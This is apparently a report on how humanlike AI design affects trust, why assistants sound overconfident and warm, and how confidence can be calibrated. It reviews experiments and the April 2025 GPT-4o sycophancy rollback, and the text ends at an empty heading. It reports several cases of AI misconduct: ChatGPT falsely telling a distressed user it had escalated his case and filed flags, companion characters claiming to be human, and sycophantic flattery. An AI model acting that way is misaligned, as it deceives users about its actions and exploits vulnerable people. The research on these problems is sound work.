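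In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries talk to a chatbot for about four minutes, then asked what had made it seem human or not. About 32 per cent mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24 per cent how well the chatbot understood their point of view and 23 per cent how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness or warmth. Yet 75 per cent of the same people rated the chatbot as conscious when given a rating scale, so some of the beliefs recorded in surveys may exist mainly because people were asked about them.

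### Seeming human and being trusted

Cohn and colleagues tested two cues while keeping the answers the same. Each of 2,165 American adults asked a simulated assistant 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Its replies began either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Some participants only read the replies, while others also heard them in a synthetic voice.

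Participants who heard the voice found the system more human-like and rated its answers as more accurate. They didn't rate the system as more trustworthy overall, see less risk in relying on it, or say they were less likely to check its answers. The system's use of "I" had no overall effect, even on how human it seemed. It made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky, but it did the opposite for answers about careers.

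*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared the responses of 1,530 adults from four generations. The voice had a similar effect in all four, although people aged 18 to 26 gave the system lower ratings for trust and accuracy. The design is so close to that of the 2024 experiment that the two may share participants, so the second result may not independently confirm the first.

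In the 2024 experiment, people who saw the system as more human-like also rated it much more trustworthy, but that correlation doesn't show that a more human manner would increase trust. The scale for human-likeness included an item on competence, which overlaps with trustworthiness, and some people may give high ratings to everything. The voice made the system seem more human but not more trustworthy.

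The same gap appears in the *REL-A.I.* study by Zhou and colleagues, which measured reliance as well as impressions. Fifty people played the trivia game with two agents that used the same epistemic markers, but one agent also began half of its replies with a greeting, such as "I'm happy to help!" The greetings raised its warmth ratings by 33 per cent but increased reliance by only 1.7 per cent on average. The paper's summary also reports that people relied 30 per cent more on agents they perceived as more competent. That figure compares groups of participants with different impressions of the agent, so it doesn't measure the effect of the greetings.

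These results suggest that a friendly opening matters far less than confident wording, which had a very large effect in the earlier version of the game. But every greeting in the later game came with an epistemic marker, and players may have focused mostly on the marker.

Competence also mattered more than warmth in conversations with a real chatbot. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 58 people talked to a chatbot whose instructions set its warmth and competence at three levels. Raising competence from the lowest level to the highest increased trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while raising warmth increased it by 0.6. Another 57 people talked to a chatbot with different levels of empathy. They trusted it about half a point more when it showed that it understood their state of mind, but not when it claimed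 to share their feelings. The instructions changed what the chatbot wrote as well as its tone, so the effect of warmth may partly reflect more helpful replies. The participants were also young, with an average age of 21.

### Larger trials and wrong answers

The largest trial found no effect of a human-like manner on trust. In the second experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States talked to GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. The most human-like version had a name, a human emoji, an informal style and varying response times. It also showed warmth and asked social questions. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and used a neutral, factual style.

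Afterwards, participants chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot in a game with real incentives. The two versions received almost exactly the same amount. The researchers expressed the gap as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

*d* = (average for the human-like version − average for the machine-like version) / standard deviation

The difference in trust between the human-like version and the other version was 0.002, and a further test ruled out differences as large as 0.2. But people sent more messages to the human-like version (*d* = 0.25), which gives a company a commercial reason to use it even if it doesn't increase trust.

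The averages may hide differences between countries. Human-like design increased self-reported trust in Brazil, while one human-like version reduced it in Japan. Each version had only about 100 users per country, and the researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory. According to the paper's summary, human-like design made the chatbot seem more human in every country, but for the most human-like version the effect was statistically significant in only three of the six (Brazil, Germany and the United States).

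*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested more directly whether people would believe a wrong answer, which a trust game about points doesn't show. The researchers gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions along with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. For one group, they had the chatbot rewrite its neutral answers in a warm style, with emojis, "Amazing question!" at the beginning and an offer of further help at the end. Participants could search the web or use other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

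People who saw the warm style agreed with wrong answers more often. The warm style roughly doubled the odds of agreement, so someone with an even chance of agreeing with the neutral version would have about a 67 per cent chance with the warm one. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from an 8 per cent increase in the odds to almost a fourfold increase. The warm style didn't significantly change how often people checked an answer or how often they got the question right. Accuracy doesn't have to fall when agreement rises, because someone who rejects the chatbot's wrong answer can still choose another wrong option.

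Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance. But warmth also multiplied the odds of agreeing with correct answers by about 1.9, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. The estimated effect on agreement with wrong answers was similar, so warmth may make people more likely to agree whether or not the chatbot is right. The experiment also compared two fairly warm chatbots, since the neutral one scored 4.8 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one scored 5.7.

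| Study | People | Change in manner | Effect on impressions | Effect on trust or reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohn and colleagues, 2024 | 2,165 | Voice added to text | More human-like | Answers seemed more accurate; overall trustworthiness unchanged |
| Cohn and colleagues, 2024 | 2,165 | "I" in place of "the system" | None | None overall |
| Zhou and colleagues | 50 | Greetings | Warmth up 33% | Reliance up 1.7% |
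| Kadambi and colleagues | 58 | Lowest to highest warmth | Human-likeness up 1.3 points of 7 | Trust up 0.6 points of 7 |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | 2,400 | Human-like style and sociability | Human-likeness up 0.4 points of 5 | None in the trust game |
| Yazan and colleagues | 199 | Answers rewritten warmly | Warmth up 0.9 points of 7 | More agreement with wrong answers; no significant change over all answers |

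Whether people checked the answers depended more on their personal habits than on the assistant's warmth. In the same experiment, 82 people opened an ordinary web page for all six questions and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to look elsewhere.

Knowledge of the subject may also matter. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, studied 1,256 people using an AI financial adviser. Among people who knew little about finance, those who saw the adviser as more human-like had more faith in its ability and saw less risk in following it, but among people who knew a lot, those who saw it as more human-like saw more risk. The researchers couldn't assign how human-like the adviser seemed to each person, so these results leave the same doubt about cause and effect as the correlations in the earlier studies.

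People may also prefer a sociable adviser without thinking it knows more. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) had 31 people discuss shares with an extroverted chatbot and a conscientious one. They were more willing to use the extroverted one (5.5 out of 7, against 4.9) but rated the two about equally for knowledge. Their rankings of the shares matched an expert's less closely after they talked to the extroverted chatbot, with an average correlation of 0.12 against 0.26. With so few people, that gap could be due to chance, and the two chatbots may also have given different advice.

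The evidence is mixed on how people react when a human-like assistant fails. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which human-like features made people more forgiving of a chatbot's errors. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) cites studies in which such features raised expectations, so a single failure made people angrier.

### Three false beliefs

A trust rating doesn't show what a user believes about an assistant. The user may wrongly believe that it is human, that it cares about them, or that it can do what it claims. An "AI" label addresses only the belief that it is human.

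Some companion chatbots tell users they are human. In early November 2026 the legal scholar Andelka Phillips asked several of them whether they were. Phillips reports in *The Ticker Tape* that a character on the companion app Nastia replied that it was "fully flesh and blood", while another said it was "not quite human". Characters on Character.AI and Kindroid also claimed to be human, but the assistant Pi said it was an AI.

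A few exchanges can't show how common such claims are, and some of the claims came from characters playing a role. Hardly anyone who opens a chat with an Oscar Wilde character will believe that Wilde is answering. The Nastia reply is harder to excuse, because the user plainly asked for information and the reply, as Phillips quotes it, gave no sign of being fiction. The low rates of anthropomorphization in DarkBench+ offer little reassurance, since that benchmark tested general-purpose models rather than companion characters. The trust experiments don't test whether people believe such claims, because participants knew they were using an AI.

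People can feel that an assistant cares about them even when they know it is software. In the ten-country survey by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 78 per cent of participants rated the chatbot as empathetic even though the researchers had told them what it was. Some may have meant only that its replies sounded empathetic. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, claims to share the user's feelings made the chatbot seem more human but didn't increase trust. The main risk of believing that a chatbot cares may therefore be emotional pressure, such as when companion chatbots make people feel guilty for leaving, rather than greater trust in the information it gives.

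False beliefs about what an assistant can do may be the most directly harmful, because people act on them. Over nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT convinced a user named Allan Brooks that he had discovered critical flaws in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, analysed more than a million words of transcripts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025).

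When Brooks realised that ChatGPT had misled him, he told it that OpenAI needed to know. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally". When Brooks asked whether that was true, it assured him that his distress had triggered an automatic alert and that ChatGPT had also triggered one manually. A few hours later he asked about the report, and ChatGPT told him that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that the conversation was awaiting human review.

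OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way to request a human review and couldn't see whether an automatic system had flagged a conversation. Brooks eventually wrote to the company's support team, which explained in its first personal reply how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. Another distressed user Adler describes, who died that April, had believed that ChatGPT was passing messages to OpenAI's executives.

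The case shows how much harm a false claim about capabilities can do, but not how much the human-like manner contributed. ChatGPT answered as a conscientious employee might, taking responsibility and giving updates. A plain "Report submitted" notice would have been just as false and perhaps more convincing, because ordinary software usually displays such a message only after something has been sent. Brooks was also sceptical and asked for confirmation, but at first he asked only the chatbot. A user can't look up the status of an internal report, unlike the rule on passport cards.

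### The case for a human manner

In the survey by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 76 per cent said they would prefer a chatbot more human-like than the one they had just used. Designers can also argue that a human-like machine needs less explanation, because people already know how to deal with other people. DeVrio and colleagues trace this argument to research on robots.

The evidence that a human-like manner has practical benefits is modest. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, participants rated the warmest chatbot about 0.5 points more useful than the least warm one on a seven-point scale. Raising a chatbot's competence made six times as much difference. The study of extroverted financial advisers also suggests that people can prefer human-like chatbots without doing better with them.

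Warmth might help people who trust assistants too little. Some of the participants studied by Yazan and colleagues rejected correct answers because they assumed the question was too hard for the chatbot. Suppose that a warm style makes people accept an extra 5 per cent of all answers, right and wrong alike. If *a* is the share of answers that are right, then

extra right answers accepted = 0.05 × *a* × *N*

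extra wrong answers accepted = 0.05 × (1 − *a*) × *N*

where *N* is the number of answers. For 1,000 answers from an assistant that is right 95 per cent of the time, people would accept about 48 more right answers and 2 or 3 more wrong ones. If only half the answers were right, as in the experiment, they would accept 25 more of each. The benefit therefore depends on the assistant's accuracy, and the warm style doesn't help users to recognise the wrong answers.

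Comfort is probably the strongest reason for a warm manner, but the trust experiments didn't measure it. Kadambi and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems outperformed physicians at tasks involving empathy, such as replying to patients' questions. Those results concern how empathetic a reply seems, and the patient may not feel better a week later.

Supporters also hope that people will tell a friendly assistant about problems they would hide from another person. DeVrio and colleagues warn that misplaced trust may lead people to disclose sensitive information without understanding the privacy risk. Someone who tells a companion chatbot about an addiction may find it easier to see a doctor afterwards, but may also have given the company a permanent record of the addiction.

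## Why do assistants sound surer and warmer than they should?

An assistant's manner comes from the text its model first learns from, the human preferences it is then trained on, and its developer's choice between versions, which depends partly on test scores. Human raters and tests both penalise doubt, which explains much of the overconfidence. Warmth is more often a deliberate choice. Training a model to be warm can also make it less accurate, though researchers disagree about how much of the lost accuracy is due to the warmth itself.

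### Learning from text

A model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and the result is called a base model. One explanation for overconfidence is that this text contains far more assertions than admissions of ignorance. People who don't know when someone was born seldom write a web page to say so, while a biographer who states the date has usually looked it up. A model can therefore learn to state birth dates confidently without learning the correct dates.

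*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a base model would make false statements even if its training text contained no errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't memorised them can only guess. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

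Base models are less overconfident than the assistants companies make from them, so training text can't be the whole explanation. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to express their confidence, the base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the versions tuned on human preferences did the reverse. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a related result for GPT-4, whose internal probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning but matched it less closely afterwards.

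### Raters dislike hedges

Zhou and colleagues blame a kind of tuning called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Training then makes the assistant more likely to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

Zhou and colleagues gave a public reward model questions about capital cities, each with the opening of a possible reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those with strengtheners (expressions of certainty) 0.82, and those with hedges (expressions of doubt) −1.86. The human choices used to train the model suggest that raters disliked doubt more than they liked certainty. Hedges appeared in 5.02 per cent of the texts they rejected and 4.47 per cent of those they chose. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95 against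 2.72 per cent). Training on such choices pushes a model towards plain statements, which readers still take as confident.

These gaps are small, and raters may have rejected the hedged texts because their content was worse. *One Bias After Another* (2026) avoids that problem by putting an expression of uncertainty in front of answers already known to be right or wrong. Every reward model in the study scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were hedged. Hedging the right answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it by an average of 22.6 per cent. Reward models therefore still penalised expressions of uncertainty two years after Zhou and colleagues described the penalty.

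### Tests reward guessing

Developers also compare models on benchmarks, and most of these give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of being right. Its expected scores are

guessing: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

answering "I don't know": 0

so guessing always pays, however slim the chance. Now suppose two models each know 700 answers out of 1,000 and have a 30 per cent chance on each of the rest. The one that guesses can expect 790 points and the one that admits ignorance gets 700. The guesser ranks higher even though it gives about 210 wrong answers and the other gives none. If a wrong answer cost a point, a 30 per cent guess would be worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and the model would do better to abstain.

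Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may still score "I don't know" below a passable answer with invented details. The researchers argue that models keep guessing because this grading rewards it, but they didn't test this by training one model with credit for "I don't know" and another without it.

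The grading rule also explains only why a model guesses, not why it leaves out the hedge, because a multiple-choice test gives "I think it's B" and "It's B" the same mark. Raters' dislike of hedges explains the omission, and together the two pressures would produce a model that guesses and states its guess plainly.

*Wrong with Confidence* (late 2026) found that 75.3 per cent of wrong answers carried no hedge, but only 2.1 per cent used assertive wording. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64 per cent against 40 per cent), yet wording separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Some questions left out what they were about, so any answer required a guess at what the user meant. Of 471 answers to such questions, only 27 stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context.

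### Training a model to be warm

Warmth can enter later, when a company gives its model a personality. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how this affects accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style. Their instructions, given in the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to use caring language and validate the user's feelings, "as if speaking directly to a trusted friend", while keeping every factual detail unchanged.

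The researchers then trained five models on the rewritten replies, and all five made more mistakes afterwards. The models were GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 32B, Mistral Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B.

| Test | What it measures | Average rise in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| MASK Disinformation | Resistance to conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
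| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 points |

The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of answers wrong, depending on the test. Error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, after allowing for differences between models and tests. The article's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, well above any of these averages. In an example from a 2026 summary by the Oxford Internet Institute, where the three researchers work, most models answer that coughing doesn't prevent a heart attack, but a warm one may call it "an interesting response".

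Ibrahim and colleagues then added a personal remark to each question. The gap in error rates between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. In another version, the user suggested a wrong answer, for instance that the capital of France is London. The warm models' error rate was then 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion.

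Four further analyses tested other explanations. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, at 734 characters against 877, but allowing for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had smaller and less consistent effects.

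In the most informative control, the researchers retrained three of the models on the same conversations, this time with replies in a direct, unemotional "cold" style. The cold models' error rates were between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than the original models'. If retraining alone had caused the warm models' extra errors, the cold models should have made more errors too. But the cold replies were also more concise, so the two versions differed in more than warmth.

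### Is the warmth to blame, or the retraining?

Six months later, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues disputed this conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026). They added a control that the first study lacked by training models on ChatGPT's original, unrewritten replies. Across three models of about 8 billion parameters, this neutral training often did as much harm as the warm training. Llama's score on TruthfulQA fell from 74 to 65 per cent either way. They attribute the losses mainly to training on long conversations that look nothing like the test questions.

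The results of the two controls conflict, possibly because they used different models. Ibrahim and colleagues left their two smallest models out of the cold experiment, while the follow-up retrained only small ones, on nearly ten times as many conversations. Small models may lose more accuracy from any retraining, as the smallest Llama did on the knowledge test.

The results of a second experiment in the follow-up are harder to reconcile with the paper's title. The researchers built a smaller training set that resembled the tests and wrote two sets of replies to it. One set was warm throughout, and the other varied its tone by subject, direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. Most of the accuracy losses disappeared, and the warm models stayed within 2 points of the originals on TruthfulQA. The results were less reassuring on a test of honesty, which checks whether a model under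 pressure contradicts what it otherwise states.

| Model | Original | Warm throughout | Tone varied by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Honesty scores fell in all three warm models, and each scored below the version that answered the same prompts in varied tones. With 125 test items, the smallest of these gaps could be due to chance, but the largest is very unlikely to be. The follow-up found no increase in sycophancy from warm training, but its test could have shown only a small one, because the original models already sided with the user about 95 per cent of the time. Together, the two studies suggest that warmth need not damage a model's general knowledge, but that applying it to every subject makes the model more likely to make statements that contradict information it has.

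A role can also make a model more agreeable. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), 9 of 13 models were more sycophantic when playing more agreeable characters. But playing any character often made models less sycophantic than they normally were, which suggests that they are already quite agreeable by default. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an assistant with no personality instructions took the user's side on 72 to 80 per cent of questions about philosophy, language research and politics.

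### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a real product is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and described what went wrong a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including changes to memory and to how recent the data was. It also added a reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

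Users complained that ChatGPT flattered them extravagantly. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

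The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of those used to decide whether to launch it measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried it and liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault, because if training had made the model too eager to please, the fault itself would improve the results.

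Restoring the earlier version didn't fully solve the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to an update from March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a preference for agreement grows during training. A simplified version of their model shows the effect. Let *p* be the share of replies that agree with a user's false belief before training, *g* the extra reward that such replies receive and *β* the strength of training. If all agreeing replies receive the same reward, and all correcting replies the same lower one, then after training

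share that agree = *p*e^(*βg*) / (*p*e^(*βg*) + 1 − *p*)

With *βg* = 1, a model that agreed 20 per cent of the time would rise to about 40 per cent, while one that agreed 1 per cent of the time would rise to less than 3 per cent. Training for approval therefore does the most harm where the model already gave mixed answers.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. For each of many prompts containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. When the researchers then picked the highest-scoring of several replies, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

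They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply, since people who hold a misconception will favour answers that confirm it. Thumbs-up data come from the people who wrote the prompts. The GPT-4o episode fits the conjecture but can't confirm it, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

*Where the goblins came from* (2026), a later account from OpenAI, more convincingly traces an unintended habit to a single reward. The company's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them. That personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. During training, however, mentions also rose at nearly the same relative rate in responses without the Nerdy instructions.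 Later models then learned from text that earlier ones had written, which included the goblins. The effects of a reward for friendliness could presumably spread in the same way, from a companion mode to answers about passport cards, and would be much harder to spot than mentions of goblins.

### By-product or business decision?

OpenAI presents both episodes as side effects of training. The other explanation is that companies keep a confident, friendly manner because it sells. There is good evidence that money is one reason for the warmth. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which users returned had become an important measure at OpenAI. According to four employees, people who tried the sycophantic version were more likely to come back to it daily. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had objected to that version's excessive validation of users, but OpenAI gave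 more weight to the usage figures.

In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* reported on the wider use of user feedback in training. In a passage that Low (2025) reproduces, a person who worked on GPT-4o says this training gave daily use a "wow" bump. According to another extract, early versions trained heavily in this way improved little in science or reasoning. Some staff had warned against overusing the method, but Altman's memo to staff that month still called for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*.

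Customers also protested to keep a model they liked. Lambert recounts in *An Introduction to Character Training* that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, the protests led the company to restore it for paying users within about a day.

There is also evidence on the other side. OpenAI withdrew the April update within days, and its next main model, GPT-5, was less validating, though some users found it cold. No one has suggested that the references to goblins increased sales. The company told the Times that it tracks whether people return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

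The commercial explanation is weaker for overconfidence. Paid raters who give hedged answers lower scores aren't customers deciding whether to renew a subscription, and the reward for guessing comes from benchmarks that mostly copy school exams. Companies do advertise their benchmark scores, so commerce may still contribute indirectly.

The two explanations for warmth probably apply to different stages. The excessive warmth of April 2025 looks like an accident of training, but the decision to release the model despite the testers' doubts rested partly on usage. A manner that a company kept for that reason would be one of Brignull's "profitable accidents". But almost all of this evidence concerns OpenAI. It comes from anonymous employees and from the company's own accounts, and the company has an interest in calling the episode a mistake.

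Launch records would be the most direct way to tell these explanations apart. They would show the error rate, sycophancy and user retention of each version a company considered. If companies usually chose the version with better retention even when it made more errors or was more sycophantic, the confident, warm manner would be a business decision, even if it first arose for another reason. The April 2025 launch involved such a conflict, but one case isn't enough to show how companies usually decide.

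Outsiders could compare a company's consumer app with the business version of the same model, which depends less on daily visits. If warmth is a by-product of ordinary training, both should have it. If the motive is commercial, the app should be warmer. To test the conjecture of Shapira and colleagues, researchers could train two copies of an open model, one on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts and one on ratings from strangers. To test confident wording, a company would need to give two groups of users the same answers, with hedges for one group and without them for the other. If hedges don't drive users away, profit is a poor explanation for leaving them out.

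## How can expressed confidence be made to match accuracy?

An assistant's expressed confidence can reliably match its accuracy only if some part of the system estimates how likely each answer is to be right. Developers then have to adjust these estimates using questions with known answers, express them in words, decide which answers to withhold, and test the result with users. Researchers can bring expressed confidence much closer to accuracy on benchmark questions, but there is far less evidence that this helps people decide which answers to believe.

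### Estimating the chance that an answer is right

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If the question is multiple choice, the probability of the letter "B" is a direct estimate of the model's confidence in B. Confidence is harder to estimate when the answer is a sentence. "You need a passport book" and "A passport card won't do" mean the same thing but split the probability between them, so a low probability for either may reflect a choice between phrasings rather than doubt about the rule. Outsiders often can't see these probabilities.

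Asking the model the same question repeatedly avoids both problems. If 18 of 20 answers say that the card isn't enough, the model's confidence is 90 per cent, however the answers are worded. This takes about 20 times as much computing as asking once, and it fails when the model has learned something false and repeats it every time.

The easiest method is to ask the model how sure it is. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues tested this in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), using 99 trivia questions and two recent models. Each model gave its confidence as a percentage along with its answer, judged in a separate request how likely that answer was to be true, and answered the question three more times. The table shows how often each method scored a right answer higher than a wrong one. Random scores would do so 50 per cent of the time.

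| Estimate | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage given with the answer | 96% | 94% |
| Percentage given in a separate call | 92% | 96% |
| Agreement with three more answers | 77% | 79% |

Agreement between repeated answers did worst, partly because the models repeated their mistakes. All three extra answers matched the original wrong answer for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Three repeats also allow only four possible scores, so more repeats might have worked better.

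The percentages are imprecise because there were so few errors, and they depend heavily on the answer key. Automatic marking counted 14 of DeepSeek's answers as wrong, but Meyer and colleagues checked them by hand and found that four were right and one question had a disputed answer. For example, the key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles instead of eight. When the key marks a confident right answer as wrong, the model appears overconfident.

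Terranova and colleagues ranked the methods almost the other way round. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities matched accuracy best, followed by agreement between answers, wording, and lastly percentages stated by the model. They tested smaller open models and measured how closely confidence matched accuracy rather than how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. Stated percentages may also have improved. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94 per cent regardless of how good their explanations were. A method that works for one model and one kind of question may not work for another.

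It is also unclear what a self-report measures. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes evidence that models produce these numbers by imitating how people write about confidence in the training text. The numbers could still be useful if they tracked accuracy, but there is no particular reason to expect them to keep doing so on unfamiliar subjects.

### Correcting the estimate

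Developers can compare any of these estimates with results on questions whose answers they know. The usual measure of the gap is the expected calibration error. Suppose an assistant gives 200 answers. It labels 100 of them 95 per cent sure, and 80 are right. It labels the other 100 as 70 per cent sure, and 70 are right. The error is

(100/200) × |0.80 − 0.95| + (100/200) × |0.70 − 0.70| = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075

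Changing the first label to 80 per cent makes it accurate and reduces the error to zero. The assistant would still give the same 50 wrong answers, however, and users would have no way to tell the 20 wrong answers in the first group from the 80 right ones. Labelling all 200 answers 75 per cent sure would also reduce the error to zero, but it would not help users decide which answers to check.

A developer therefore also needs the second measure, shown in the table above. In this example, a right answer scores higher than a wrong one about 57 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Relabelling does not change this figure because it keeps the labels in the same order.

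Yeh and colleagues used a standard correction called Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, *w* and *b*, to a sample of answers already marked right or wrong:

corrected confidence = σ(*w* × logit(*m*) + *b*)

Here *m* is the original estimate. The logit function maps values between 0 and 1 onto the entire number line, and σ reverses this. Changing *b* moves every estimate up or down, and changing *w* spreads them out or pulls them together. As long as *w* is positive, the estimates stay in the same order, so this correction can't be used to tell which answers are wrong either.

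The correction's effect also depends on the questions used to fit it. When Yeh and colleagues fitted it to part of a reading-comprehension benchmark and tested it on the rest, the calibration error of the final wording fell by 59 per cent. When they fitted it to general exam questions instead, the error on the reading benchmark fell by only 31 per cent. An assistant answers questions about subjects as different as travel rules, medicines and tax, and a company may have few marked answers for fitting the correction to some of them.

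### From a number to a phrase

Yeh and colleagues' method, Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration, puts the corrected estimate into words. They built a dictionary of phrases ranging from "my random guess is" to "without a doubt". A language model wrote up to 20 sentences using each phrase, and three small models rated how confident each sentence sounded. For a new answer, the system finds the five phrases with ratings closest to the corrected estimate, and another model rewrites the answer to sound about that confident. If the estimate for the passport answer were 60 per cent, "You can fly to Canada" might become "You can probably fly to Canada".

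They tested the method on five open models and three benchmarks, and compared it with instructing the models to hedge when uncertain. The table gives the calibration error of the wording, averaged across the five models, with confidence estimated from the agreement between 20 answers.

| Benchmark | Original answers | Told to hedge | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
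| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Telling the models to hedge barely helped, except for one model on the exam questions. Rewriting roughly halved the error. Some of the remaining error came from turning numbers into phrases, since the corrected numbers had an average error of only 0.06 before that step.

The wording of the rewritten answers was still a poor guide to which ones were wrong. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right one was worded more confidently 59 to 66 per cent of the time, depending on the benchmark, compared with 50 to 61 per cent for the original wording. More accurate confidence estimates would help more here than a better way of putting them into words.

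Yeh and colleagues also introduce Faithfulness Divergence, a measure of how badly a single answer misleads. It treats readers' ratings as a belief and calculates how far that belief would have to change to match the truth, giving more weight to beliefs that readers share. In one comparison, wrong answers that nearly all raters judged confident averaged 2.9, compared with 0.5 for those that divided the raters. The ordinary calibration error, which averages over many answers, does not capture this difference.

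The rewritten answers were tested only on the same three small models that had rated the dictionary, not on people. The models' ratings correlated closely with human ratings of common hedges (0.85, where 1 is perfect), but that doesn't show how people would rely on the answers. The dictionary is also only in English, and other languages would need their own because their speakers interpret hedges differently.

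Training a model to hedge well would avoid the rewriting and the repeated answers. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, to do this. On one set of questions, the trained model's wording was a better guide to accuracy than stated percentages or agreement between answers. The training treated the average human rating of each phrase as its true meaning, a limitation the paper acknowledges because readers disagree so much.

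### When to give no answer

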